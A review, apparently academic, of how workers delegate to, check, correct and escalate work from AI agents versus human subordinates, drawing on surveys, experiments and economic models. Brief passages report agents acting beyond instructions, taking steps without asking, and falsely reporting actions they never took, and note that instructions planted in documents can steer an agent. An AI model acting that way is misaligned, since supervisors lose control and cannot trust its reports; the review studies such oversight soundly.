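# How workers delegate, correct and escalate when they supervise AI agents rather than people

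## What a supervisor decides and how AI and human subordinates can be compared

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions toward a goal, rather than only answer questions. Companies now use agents to write code, process invoices, draft reports and handle correspondence. Agents still need a supervisor, which here means any worker who assigns or approves work done by a person or an agent, whatever their job title. Supervisors have long experience with people, but few studies have directly compared agents with human subordinates to see how far the same habits suit software.

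### The four choices

A finance manager can write a quarterly budget report herself, or she can delegate it to a junior analyst or an AI agent with access to the accounts. *Delegation* means handing a task or a decision to another party, human or AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation is more than dividing a job into parts, because it also passes on authority and settles who answers for the outcome. Whether to delegate depends partly on how hard the result is to verify and whether anyone can undo it. The manager can check a budget table against the ledger in an hour and throw away a bad draft. A sales forecast for next year is much harder to verify, and nobody can recall a report once the agent has emailed it to the board. The paper suggests that for high-stakes tasks, monitoring an agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

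*Checking* means that the supervisor inspects delegated work before accepting it. The manager might add up the columns again, trace a few figures to their invoices, or just skim. The amount of checking supervisors do is a poor guide to how well they do it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence also stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. So a study that records only how long supervisors spend on a document, or how sure they feel when they sign it, has not measured how well they checked it.

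*Correction* means changing the work, sending it back, or instructing the subordinate so that the error does not recur. These acts have different benefits. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw their workflow. When a review turned up a problem, the developers either prompted the agent again or fixed the code by hand, often because that was quicker. Some also wrote the lesson into a file that guides the agent in later tasks. In the budget case, a manager who replaces a wrong exchange rate without telling the analyst or editing the agent's standing instructions has a correct report, but little reason to expect the right rate next quarter.

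*Escalation* is the supervisor's referral of work or a problem to another reviewer or a higher level, as when the manager asks the controller whether a cost belongs in this year's accounts. Such referrals are hard to interpret because they may reflect prudence or a wish to avoid the checking. The word also covers a subordinate's referral to the supervisor. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected users' complaints about agents from Reddit. In 4.2% of the failures that users described, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it stopped to ask when it should have carried on. How often an agent asks for help and how often its supervisor seeks a second opinion are separate behaviours, and a study of one does not measure the other.

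### Adviser, teammate or subordinate

An AI system can have at least three roles, and research often conflates them. As an adviser, it offers the manager an opinion or a forecast, and she decides. As a teammate, it works beside her on a shared document. As a subordinate, it takes an assignment and returns a finished product, or acts on her behalf, and she is accountable for the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a similar scale of authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes records or equipment. The same model may operate at every level of that scale in one morning.

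The teammate role is the least clear because nobody has settled the chain of command. Participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) did not know who controlled the team's agent or who could give it feedback, and one compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Some wanted the agent to remind colleagues about unfinished tasks, while others resisted being managed by software.

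*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) observes that research has mostly treated AI as an adviser or predictor, and much less as a party that acts on shared work. There are several reasons not to apply findings about AI advice to supervision by assuming that someone who takes an algorithm's advice will also trust its work.

In a typical advice experiment, the participant makes an estimate, sees a recommendation and can then revise the estimate. The researcher measures how much weight the participant gave the recommendation. A supervisor who delegates a report often has no estimate of her own, because she delegated the work to avoid producing one. She must decide how much effort to spend looking for faults in the report. Responsibility also differs between the two situations, which is why Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, treats them separately.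 The survey gives anchoring, confusion and false confidence as the typical problems with advice. Among the problems with delegation and the power to override are shifting blame, rejecting the machine defensively and conforming to it too readily. The participant's position matters even among advice studies. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* had to separate people who only judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it.

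The most direct evidence comes from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that kept the AI model constant and changed only its role. In groups of three, 243 people played three bargaining games, trading coloured chips that each player privately valued differently. In one game the AI was an adviser that proposed moves, in another it commented on the player's own proposal, and in the third it was a delegate that could take the turn itself. The adviser was preferred by 44% of participants and the delegate by 19%. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available, because players with an adviser kept editing or ignoring proposals that were better than their own. People's liking for an AI adviser therefore did not predict much about their willingness to delegate or how well delegation would turn out. The game was stylised and had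 no human delegate, so it provides evidence about the AI's role but not about how AI compares with people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) addresses a related question, comparing which adviser people select when the AI would be consulting, drafting or acting for them.

### How an AI subordinate may differ from a human one

Most claims about how an AI agent differs from a junior analyst rest on argument, with little measurement. They are best read as hypotheses. If a difference matters, it should change how supervisors delegate, check, correct or escalate.

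A manager can promote a human analyst, withhold his bonus or move him to another desk. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that none of these measures works on an AI system, even one with a job description and performance targets. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and that some person must therefore be responsible for the process. Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation to someone who knows more than the boss and may want something else, relies on incentives to align the two parties' interests. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an AI agent has no such rival interests, though its dispositions may diverge from what the supervisor specified. It is unclear whether a supervisor should check an AI agent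 more than an equally skilled analyst, because no penalty deters carelessness, or less, because the agent gains nothing by shirking.

**Learning from correction.** An analyst who is told once that the board counts leases as debt will probably remember it, and may work out what else the board cares about. Baum and colleagues describe human delegation as dependent on this kind of learning. People absorb an organisation's purposes through training and from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Neither is reliable with an agent, so the supervisor has to write the purposes down beforehand. Developers are narrowing this gap by adding memory to agents. The instruction files that Park and colleagues saw are an early form of such memory, but they contain only the lessons that somebody thought to record.

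**Private information.** The analyst knows how carefully he reconciled the accounts, but the manager does not. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that often lies with whoever has the information. With an AI agent, the manager can in principle read a log of every step, but she may not have time, and the agent's own summary can be wrong. In Mittal and colleagues' data, 10.3% of the failures were reports of actions that the agent never took. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) adds that people signal the limits of what they know by hedging in ways their colleagues have learned to read, while current AI systems write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

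**Speed and volume.** Dykstra argues that meetings, sign-offs and audits developed around the pace of human work, and that agents can overwhelm them. In management research, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively is called the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to ask how many agents one person can oversee without fatigue or too many mistakes. Better agents increase the pressure on supervisors because they complete longer assignments, each of which leaves more to inspect.

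**Kinds of error.** Users in the Reddit data complained about agents that ignored explicit instructions (13.0% of failures), strayed beyond the task (7.5%) or kept running without making progress (15.4%). Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. This suggests that supervisors may miss the worst failures when they check an agent's work, although the ratings describe perceptions and the researchers did not ask the same questions about human subordinates. Dykstra adds manipulation as a source of error. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its work, for instance by planting an instruction in a document it reads, whereas to steer the analyst they would have to deceive the analyst personally.

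Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share involving wasted resources and stopping at the wrong time rose. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show whether failures became rarer overall. Mittal and colleagues think users may have begun to hand over larger tasks as agents got better at following instructions. Zhu and Cai, reviewing research to August 2026, find stronger evidence for agents' ability to act in more places than for their ability to finish tasks reliably, recover from mistakes or stay within their authority.

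**The ability to object.** Suppose the manager asks a subordinate to move some of this year's costs into next year's budget. Organisations often expect subordinates to question an illegal or unethical order, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that chatbots also often decline requests that violate limits their provider has programmed. But either may fail to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience so steep that juniors stop voicing concerns. An agent may instead carry out the order because its training has given it a tendency to follow instructions and please the user, which developers can change from one model to the next.

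A manager has a duty of care to the analyst, which includes reasonable hours, fair treatment and some chance to improve. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes delegation as a source of motivation and personal development for staff, provided they have the skills, get feedback and enjoy some autonomy. Giving the analyst the budget report partly serves to train him, and the manager loses that benefit when the agent writes it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* argues that delegating to AI creates fewer interpersonal difficulties because there is no relationship or standing to protect. If so, supervisors should find it easier to give an agent tedious work and to send a draft back a fifth time. Greater capability would not by itself change this difference, or the absence of sanctions for agents.

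### Three comparisons, and what each can show

Some studies of these differences compare how a manager treats an AI agent's report with how she treats a human analyst's. The result depends on who the human is. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, reviewed 84 experiments and found that reactions varied with the algorithm's role and performance and with the human's expertise and social distance. A manager who prefers an agent to a new graduate might therefore not prefer it to the controller.

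Other studies compare delegating to an AI with doing the task oneself. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, each player chose on every turn between using the AI and moving manually. Someone who declines the AI in such a design may distrust it, or may prefer not to delegate the decision to anyone. Only a condition with a human delegate can separate this preference for decision autonomy from a dislike of machines.

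Other studies compare two labels for AI. They attribute the same output to "an AI tool" in one condition and to "an AI employee" in the other, meaning an agent that an organisation presents as a member of staff, as some firms now do. These studies measure the effect of the label, but without a human condition they cannot show whether supervisors treat AI and people differently.

The choice of comparison also affects three terms that recur in this research. *Algorithm aversion* means relying on an algorithm less than its performance warrants, or less than on an equally good human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term *algorithm appreciation* for the opposite pattern, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes their work and reports that the effect weakened when the alternative was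 the participant's own estimate instead of another adviser's. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) groups it with appreciation as a route to over-reliance. None of the three is a fixed trait. The same manager could show both aversion and appreciation, which Irlenbusch treats as patterns that depend on context.

AI and human work are also hard to compare because the work itself usually differs. Suppose the analyst's budget report contains ten errors and the agent's contains five, and the manager finds six in the first and three in the second. She caught half as many errors in the agent's report, but 60% of the errors in each. If each report contained ten errors, but the analyst's were typing slips and the agent's were plausible figures with no source, she might find fewer in the agent's report even if she looked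 just as hard. Ordinary workplace records add a selection problem, since managers choose which tasks go to agents and may pick the easy ones. Randomly assigning tasks would remove the selection problem but not the difference in quality.

Researchers can compare how people supervise AI and human subordinates by keeping the work the same and changing only its stated source. Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents with built-in errors, including budget documents for those in finance, and varied whether they attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Because the errors were the same in every group, any difference in how many the managers caught must come from their beliefs about the source or from chance.

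That belief can combine a judgement that algorithms are less able with a plain dislike of choosing them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two and found no systematic preference for human answers when participants evaluated responses to economic questions. A manager who skims a report labelled as an agent's may be careless, or she may have learned from a year of such reports that they rarely contain mistakes. An experiment with identical documents can show that she skims, but not whether she is wrong to do so, because that depends on how good the agent's reports really are and the experiment fixes their quality in advance.

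## Economic models of delegating, checking and escalating

Whether a manager is wrong to skim a report depends on how likely it is to contain a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do and how good she is at finding it. Economists have built models around these quantities, mostly for human subordinates, though in a few recent ones the subordinate is an AI. The models show what a sensible supervisor would do if certain assumptions held, which makes it easier to see where those assumptions fail for AI agents. They are not evidence of how supervisors behave.

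### Why close checking can discourage a person

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project without knowing which projects are any good. Suppose the finance manager asks the analyst to find a way of cutting the department's costs. Some options would save money, but at least one would be a disaster, so neither of them would pick one at random. If the analyst investigates, there is a probability e that he learns what every option would do. The manager can also investigate, and she succeeds with probability E. For both of them, each further increase in the probability of success takes more effort than the last.

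Their interests overlap only partly. The manager's favourite option is worth B to her, and the analyst's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far she can trust his preferences. The analyst gets a private benefit b from his own favourite, perhaps because it spares him tedious work, and βb on average from hers.

The manager has formal authority, the right to decide. If her own investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite whatever the analyst recommends. If hers fails and his succeeds, she approves his proposal, because it is better than doing nothing and she has no basis for improving on it. In that case he has real authority. Before the cost of effort, their expected payoffs are:

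- Manager: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B
- Analyst: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b

The analyst's effort appears only in the second half of his payoff, where (1 − E) multiplies it. His search benefits him only when the manager has not found her own answer, so he has less reason to try when she investigates harder.

As an invented example, let B be 100 and α be 0.8, and suppose the analyst's effort e equals 1 − E. If the manager investigates lightly, with E at 0.2, the analyst succeeds with probability 0.8 and her expected benefit is 71.2. If she raises E to 0.5, his probability of success drops to 0.5 and her expected benefit falls to 70. She is far more likely to know the answer herself but slightly worse off, even before counting her own time.

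Not all checking has this effect. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everybody knows beforehand what counts as bad behaviour, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling, and closer inspection makes people behave better. A budget report can involve both kinds of checking. The analyst has a reason to be careful if his manager re-adds the columns, but if she also redoes his analysis of which costs to cut, he has a reason to stop doing that analysis.

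The manager can also give the analyst the formal right to decide. His reward for extra effort then rises from (1 − E)·b to (1 − βE)·b, because she can no longer overrule him when both know the answer. With E and β both at 0.5, it rises from 0.5b to 0.75b. But she must sometimes accept his preferred option when she would have chosen another. Delegating therefore suits decisions that matter little to her, or on which she trusts him. It suits her less if she already knows the subject well, since his initiative then adds little.

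A manager with many subordinates has less time to investigate each one's work, so each shows more initiative. Aghion and Tirole find that the best team is therefore large enough to overload the manager, to the point that the last person hired would lose the firm money if everyone's effort stayed the same. A promise to leave subordinates alone would not have the same effect, because a manager with free time would be tempted to interfere.

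### What remains of that cost with an AI agent

Expecting the manager to accept its proposal does not make an AI agent try harder. Its chance of finding a good option depends on the underlying model, the instructions and the computing time it gets. In the numerical example, if the agent's chance of success stays at 0.8 while the manager raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, her expected payoff rises from 71.2 to 82 instead of falling to 70, as it does with a human agent. In this economic model, the manager therefore has a reason to check an AI agent more closely than an equally capable person on open-ended work.

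Audits also lose their deterrent effect when the worker is an AI agent. A taxpayer who expects an inspection fills in the form more carefully, but an agent is no more careful when its report is likely to be checked, unless its developers have trained it to be. The value of checking an agent therefore comes only from the errors the supervisor catches and what she does to prevent later ones.

The boss's time is as valuable as before, and she can lose control in the same way. A manager who receives forty agent-written reports a day and reads none of them has handed real authority to the agents. α can also be less than 1 for an agent, because the agent may have misread the purpose of the task. Urgency makes the loss of control worse. In another version of the model, the boss can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and each day of delay reduces profit. The sooner the project will become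 obsolete, the more likely she is to approve it after a cursory look.

The argument for overloading the manager does not apply to AI agents, because it depends on people taking more initiative when she has less time for them, and agents do not. A firm should stop adding agents once the next one would earn less than the manager's attention to it is worth.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at some cost. She does so only when the damage would exceed that cost. The arrangement preserves some initiative when the subordinate is a person, but its merit with an AI agent depends almost entirely on how much it costs her to undo the action.

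### People who work alongside the AI

People who work with an AI agent still need motivation, even if the agent does not. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider a firm that can assign a decision to a human or to an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the firm wants. The human has to spend effort learning what each option is worth, and has little reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. When the firm needs that effort, it is more likely to give the human the authority. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased, because the human's knowledge would rarely matter if the AI were nearly perfect. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger that people will metaphorically "fall asleep at the wheel".

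When the agent is an AI, the supervisor may be the one who makes less effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her checking discourages the analyst, whereas in this model a good AI discourages her from learning enough to check it. This model compares a human decision-maker with an AI one and isn't based on measured data, but it is a reason to look for lost effort among the people who oversee agents.

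People also differ from machines in that they can hide their preferences. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm with two kinds of task, which either workers or a machine can do. The tasks might be reconciling accounts and phoning suppliers. The firm knows how productive each worker is at both, but not which one each worker finds more burdensome. It must also keep each worker's perceived workload below the level at which they burn out or leave. The machine uses a known amount of computing and has no preferences.

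The best scheme lets workers choose from a menu of assignments and then swap one kind of task for the other at set rates, which reveals their preferences. When the firm already knows those preferences fairly well, automating one task makes the other easier to get done, because workers have more time for it. But when the firm knows little about them, automation can make the other task harder to get done. For example, if an agent takes over most of the reconciliations, the manager has less to offer workers in exchange for phoning suppliers.

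Valenzuela-Stookey's basic model keeps wages fixed, although an extension adds competing firms. It also assumes that only preferences are private and that the firm always knows how well workers and the machine perform. A manager reading a report seldom knows that much about its quality, whether it came from a person or an agent. The model does explain why delegating to a person requires a conversation about workload while delegating to an agent doesn't, and why giving the agent one job can change how the other jobs are divided.

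### Passing exceptions upward

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), hierarchies exist so that workers can escalate problems. It would be wasteful for everyone to learn everything, and it is costly to match each problem with someone who knows the answer. Production workers therefore learn to handle the common or easy problems and refer the rest to specialists. In this model, a referral is an efficient use of knowledge rather than a sign of failure.

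Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to a version of this model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Problems vary in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of them and takes the rest to a "solver". Each request takes the solver a fraction h of the time a worker spends on one task, whether or not she knows the answer. One solver can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. If h is 0.5, she can support five workers who solve 60% of their problems alone, or ten who solve 80%.

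All AI agents in the model have the same fixed knowledge. The outcome depends on whether they know as much as the people who were workers before AI arrived ("basic" AI) or as much as the solvers who answered those workers' questions ("advanced" AI). Basic agents do routine work, and the most knowledgeable humans move to supervising them. The remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable people, so they solve fewer problems. Advanced agents answer questions for the least knowledgeable workers, and some former solvers return to routine work.

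The effect on spans of control can be large. In one of the paper's illustrations, h is 0.5 and agents solve 42.5% of problems. Before AI, the most knowledgeable solver supports a team of about eight and a half people, each of whom can solve roughly three quarters of their problems. Afterwards she supports about three and a half agents, because each brings her more exceptions and so takes more of her time, even if it is cheap to run.

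Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. Firms in their model have two layers, so a worker can refer a problem only once. Workers who can solve almost as many problems as the AI prefer to ask a human, even if the AI is free, because the AI is unlikely to solve a problem they could not.

In all these cases the subordinate knows when it is stuck. That is a strong assumption for an AI agent, which may not signal uncertainty. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the AI does the easiest tasks but gets some of them wrong, and the firm requires workers to check every output and redo the faulty ones. In one setting, a check takes half as long as doing the task by hand and a repair takes 80% as long. If the AI takes over 40% of tasks and gets a fifth of those wrong, the firm saves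 only about 14% of its workers' time.

The firm in this setting responds by hiring fewer but more knowledgeable workers. They have to know enough to recognise the AI's mistakes, and a smaller workforce makes expertise more affordable. Better-informed workers escalate less, so the share of problems that reach the experts falls from 35% to about 25%. If the AI instead extends what each worker can do, the firm can hire less knowledgeable people. In every arrangement that Xu and colleagues examine, the number of workers per expert first shrinks as AI improves, then grows.

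### When a second opinion is worth its cost

In an illustrative example, a report is wrong with probability p = 0.10, and an uncaught error costs L = 1,000. Checking the report costs the manager 30 and catches a share d = 0.6 of errors, which can then be corrected at no cost. The check prevents an expected loss of p·d·L = 60, more than the 30 it costs, so she should make it.

If she finds nothing, the probability that the report is still wrong is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), or 0.04/0.94, about 4.3%. She could send it to a second reviewer, who catches 80% of the remaining errors. That review is worth 0.043 × 0.8 × 1,000, or about 34. If it costs 40, she should accept the report without it.

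If she knows the subject less well and catches only 40% of errors, the remaining risk after a clean check is 0.06/0.96 = 6.25%, and the second review is worth 50. Escalating is now worthwhile, as it is whenever her detection rate is below about 53%. Checking and escalating are substitutes, so a supervisor who checks less effectively can be right to escalate more.

The total expected costs, including losses from uncaught errors, show a further possibility:

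| What the manager does | If she catches 60% | If she catches 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts the report unchecked | 100 | 100 |
| Checks it and accepts it if she finds nothing | 70 | 90 |
| Checks it and refers it if she finds nothing | 75.6 | 80.4 |
| Refers it without checking | 60 | 60 |

At these costs, she should skip her own check and send everything to the reviewer. Few organisations could allow that, because the reviewer's time is scarce, and this scarcity is Garicano's reason for having a hierarchy. If the true cost of a referral is 55 instead of 40, the stronger checker should check and accept, for a total cost of 70, and the weaker one should refer without checking, for a total cost of 75.

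The second reviewer must also be able to find errors the first one missed. If both learned the subject from the same manual, the second might catch only half of those errors. The second review would then be worth about 31 even to the weaker checker, which is less than its cost of 40, so she should not ask for it.

### The same example with an analyst and an agent

Suppose the analyst's reports are wrong 10% of the time and the agent's 6%, but the agent's errors are plausible and the manager catches only 40% of them. Her check of the agent's report is worth 24, less than the 30 it costs. Sending the report straight to the expert reviewer is worth 48 and costs 40. So she might reasonably check the analyst's reports herself and send the agent's to the expert, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

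**Repeated errors.** An analyst and an agent each write twenty reports. Each of the analyst's reports has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The agent has a 10% chance of misreading one instruction and getting all twenty wrong. Left unchecked, each batch loses 2,000 on average. The manager has to check all twenty of the analyst's reports, at a cost of 600, to prevent 1,200 of that loss. Checking one of the agent's reports costs 30 and prevents the same amount, provided she corrects the whole batch before any of it goes out. If that check finds nothing, escalating the same report to a second reviewer is worth about 680, many times what it costs.

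Errors may also cluster in time. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) fitted models to records of coding agents and to runs of a benchmark of agent tasks. Models in which each incident raises the chance of another predicted new data better than models that ignored past incidents. The manager should therefore revise p as incidents occur. If one discovered error raises the agent's error rate from 5% to 20%, the value of a check that catches 60% of errors rises from 30, which equals its cost, to 120. Yan and colleagues use the clustering to calculate how much to verify, when a person should take over and when the agent should resume, allowing for the cost of each handover. Their solution assumes that verification makes further incidents less likely, which the data on clustering do not establish.

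**Teaching.** When the manager finds an error in the analyst's report, she can explain it to him. If each explanation prevents later losses of 300, the value of her check rises by 0.06 × 300 = 18, to 78. If she records a correction in an agent's instructions, every agent that uses those instructions may benefit, whereas only the analyst benefits from her explanation until he passes it on.

If close scrutiny costs 35 in lost goodwill and initiative, checking the analyst costs 65 in total, which is more than the firm gains from it unless the 18 from teaching is included. Checking the agent causes no such loss. But escalation takes up a person's time whether an analyst or an agent wrote the report. A firm that replaces analysts with agents may therefore relieve the people being checked but overload those who do the second reviews.

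**Who bears the loss.** So far we have assumed that the manager bears the full cost of an error. If she bears only 400 of the 1,000, checking the analyst's report is worth 24 to her and she skips it, though it is worth 60 to the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a model on this gap between the worker's interest and the firm's. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. In the model, small differences in ability can lead one worker to do everything by hand and another to delegate everything.

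Better AI can leave the employer worse off even when the worker makes no mistake and has no bias in favour of machines. In the model's default case, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who cannot check the AI's output at all, and who values avoiding the effort of the task at 1, would lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 from the lower chance of success if she delegated, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7, which is less than the value of the effort she avoids, so she delegates. The employer then loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 and recovers only 0.3 through her lighter workload.

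To show how a firm might estimate such quantities, Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time per case but was less accurate, matching the experts completely in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% when working alone. The AI alone matched them completely in 36.8%. Under the model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The exercise does not test the model, and the AI served as an adviser.

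### Predictions and omissions

The models predict that supervisors will check an agent's open-ended work more closely than a person's, and that one error will lead them to recheck more of an agent's output if they expect it to repeat mistakes. They also predict that supervisors who know they check poorly will refer more work. Wiles and colleagues measured such referrals in their experiment, but a higher referral rate for AI work could mean that managers think the AI errs more often, doubt their ability to spot its errors, or expect the second reviewer to know more about AI.

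The weakest assumption is that supervisors know their own detection rate, which the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* evidently did not. A manager who thinks she catches 60% of errors but catches only 40% will value a second review at 34 when it is worth 50, and will accept reports she should refer. Huang and colleagues find a similar problem with beliefs about the AI. Workers who overrate it delegate too much, and those who underrate it do too much by hand.

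Detection rates also change. Xu and colleagues cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who show that keeping people vigilant can cost more as an AI's errors become rarer, and Siderius and colleagues (2026), who model how reliance on AI erodes expertise over time. The worked example keeps the detection rate d fixed, so it understates the danger of a long run of clean reports.

People may also care about who decides, not only about the result. In Aghion and Tirole's model, authority matters only because it affects which project goes ahead and how much effort people make. A manager who prefers to decide for herself would keep some decisions that she would delegate under the model, whether to an analyst or an agent. The models also leave out the relief of sharing responsibility with a second reviewer, which could make her escalate a report even when the review finds too few errors to justify its cost.

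## Experiments on how people react to machine errors and human errors

In the economic models, a supervisor who finds an error raises her estimate of the chance that the next report is wrong, and she calculates this the same way for a human analyst and an AI agent. Psychologists have tested whether people treat human and machine errors alike. Most of their experiments concern advice or forecasts, and the early ones used simple statistical formulas, so they are only indirect evidence of how people supervise AI agents.

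### How algorithm aversion got its name

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the role of a university admissions officer. They read eight facts about a past business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the outcomes, another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the outcomes, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

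People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in this task, and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person make forecasts saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it make a forecast. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

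Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fourth study is closer to a supervisor's position, because its 354 participants chose between the model and another person. This time confidence fell in both, from 3.30 to 2.86 for the model and from 3.11 to 2.79 for the person. Seeing the person's errors still did not significantly reduce the share who bet on that person. But the contrast in confidence, which people often cite as proof that we forgive human errors but not machine errors, was much clearer when participants chose between the model and themselves.

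Losing confidence in a model after seeing its errors can be reasonable. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was equivalent to 6. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer, but they made the mistake of switching to a less accurate forecaster.

Participants also rated the human forecaster as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. That is a fair description of a fixed formula, but it is less clearly true of an AI agent, which may improve if somebody corrects its instructions.

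### A small amount of control

In the 2015 experiments, participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants change the forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

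People were more likely to accept a model they could adjust, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In an online study with 816 people, 47% accepted a model they could not adjust, 71% accepted one they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles or up to 5, and 68% accepted one they could adjust by up to 2. In a third study, people received feedback on a first round of forecasts and then chose a method for the second. More than 80% of each group kept using the model in some way, most of them with adjustments, even though they had seen it make errors.

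A supplementary study with about 2,000 people included the human comparison that the main studies lack. Some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts and others could use another participant's, and the researchers told both groups that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the algorithm from 46% to 69% and use of the person from 21% to 41%. The gains were similar, which suggests that they reflect a desire for control over the decision and not a dislike of machines. Whether or not they could adjust the forecasts, participants used the algorithm more than the person, even though they believed the two were equally inaccurate.

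*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on other remedies for aversion and found a small but real average effect of 0.23.

### The opposite result

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they believed it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and predictions of who would find whom attractive (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision-making, were told about the attraction experiment, they predicted on average that participants would give more weight to the advice from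 people.

In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate should determine their bonus. They chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time and over their own 66% of the time.

These results are consistent with those of 2015, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm err. In the earlier experiments, people who had seen no errors either preferred the model or were indifferent. Findings on how people react after an error differ, though. Logg and colleagues cite a study by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred a computer's argument to a human's after seeing the computer make mistakes.

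In one experiment, seventy professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. A senior controller may likewise dismiss an agent's sound work because she dismisses most people's work.

All three papers are now mainly of historical interest, because their "algorithms" were formulas or averages that gave a single number. People could not ask them questions or correct a misunderstanding.

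### The average effect and what reverses it

Researchers have since run enough experiments to pool the results. They usually report the difference between reactions to AI and to people as Cohen's *d*, which measures it in standard deviations. A *d* of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is moderate.

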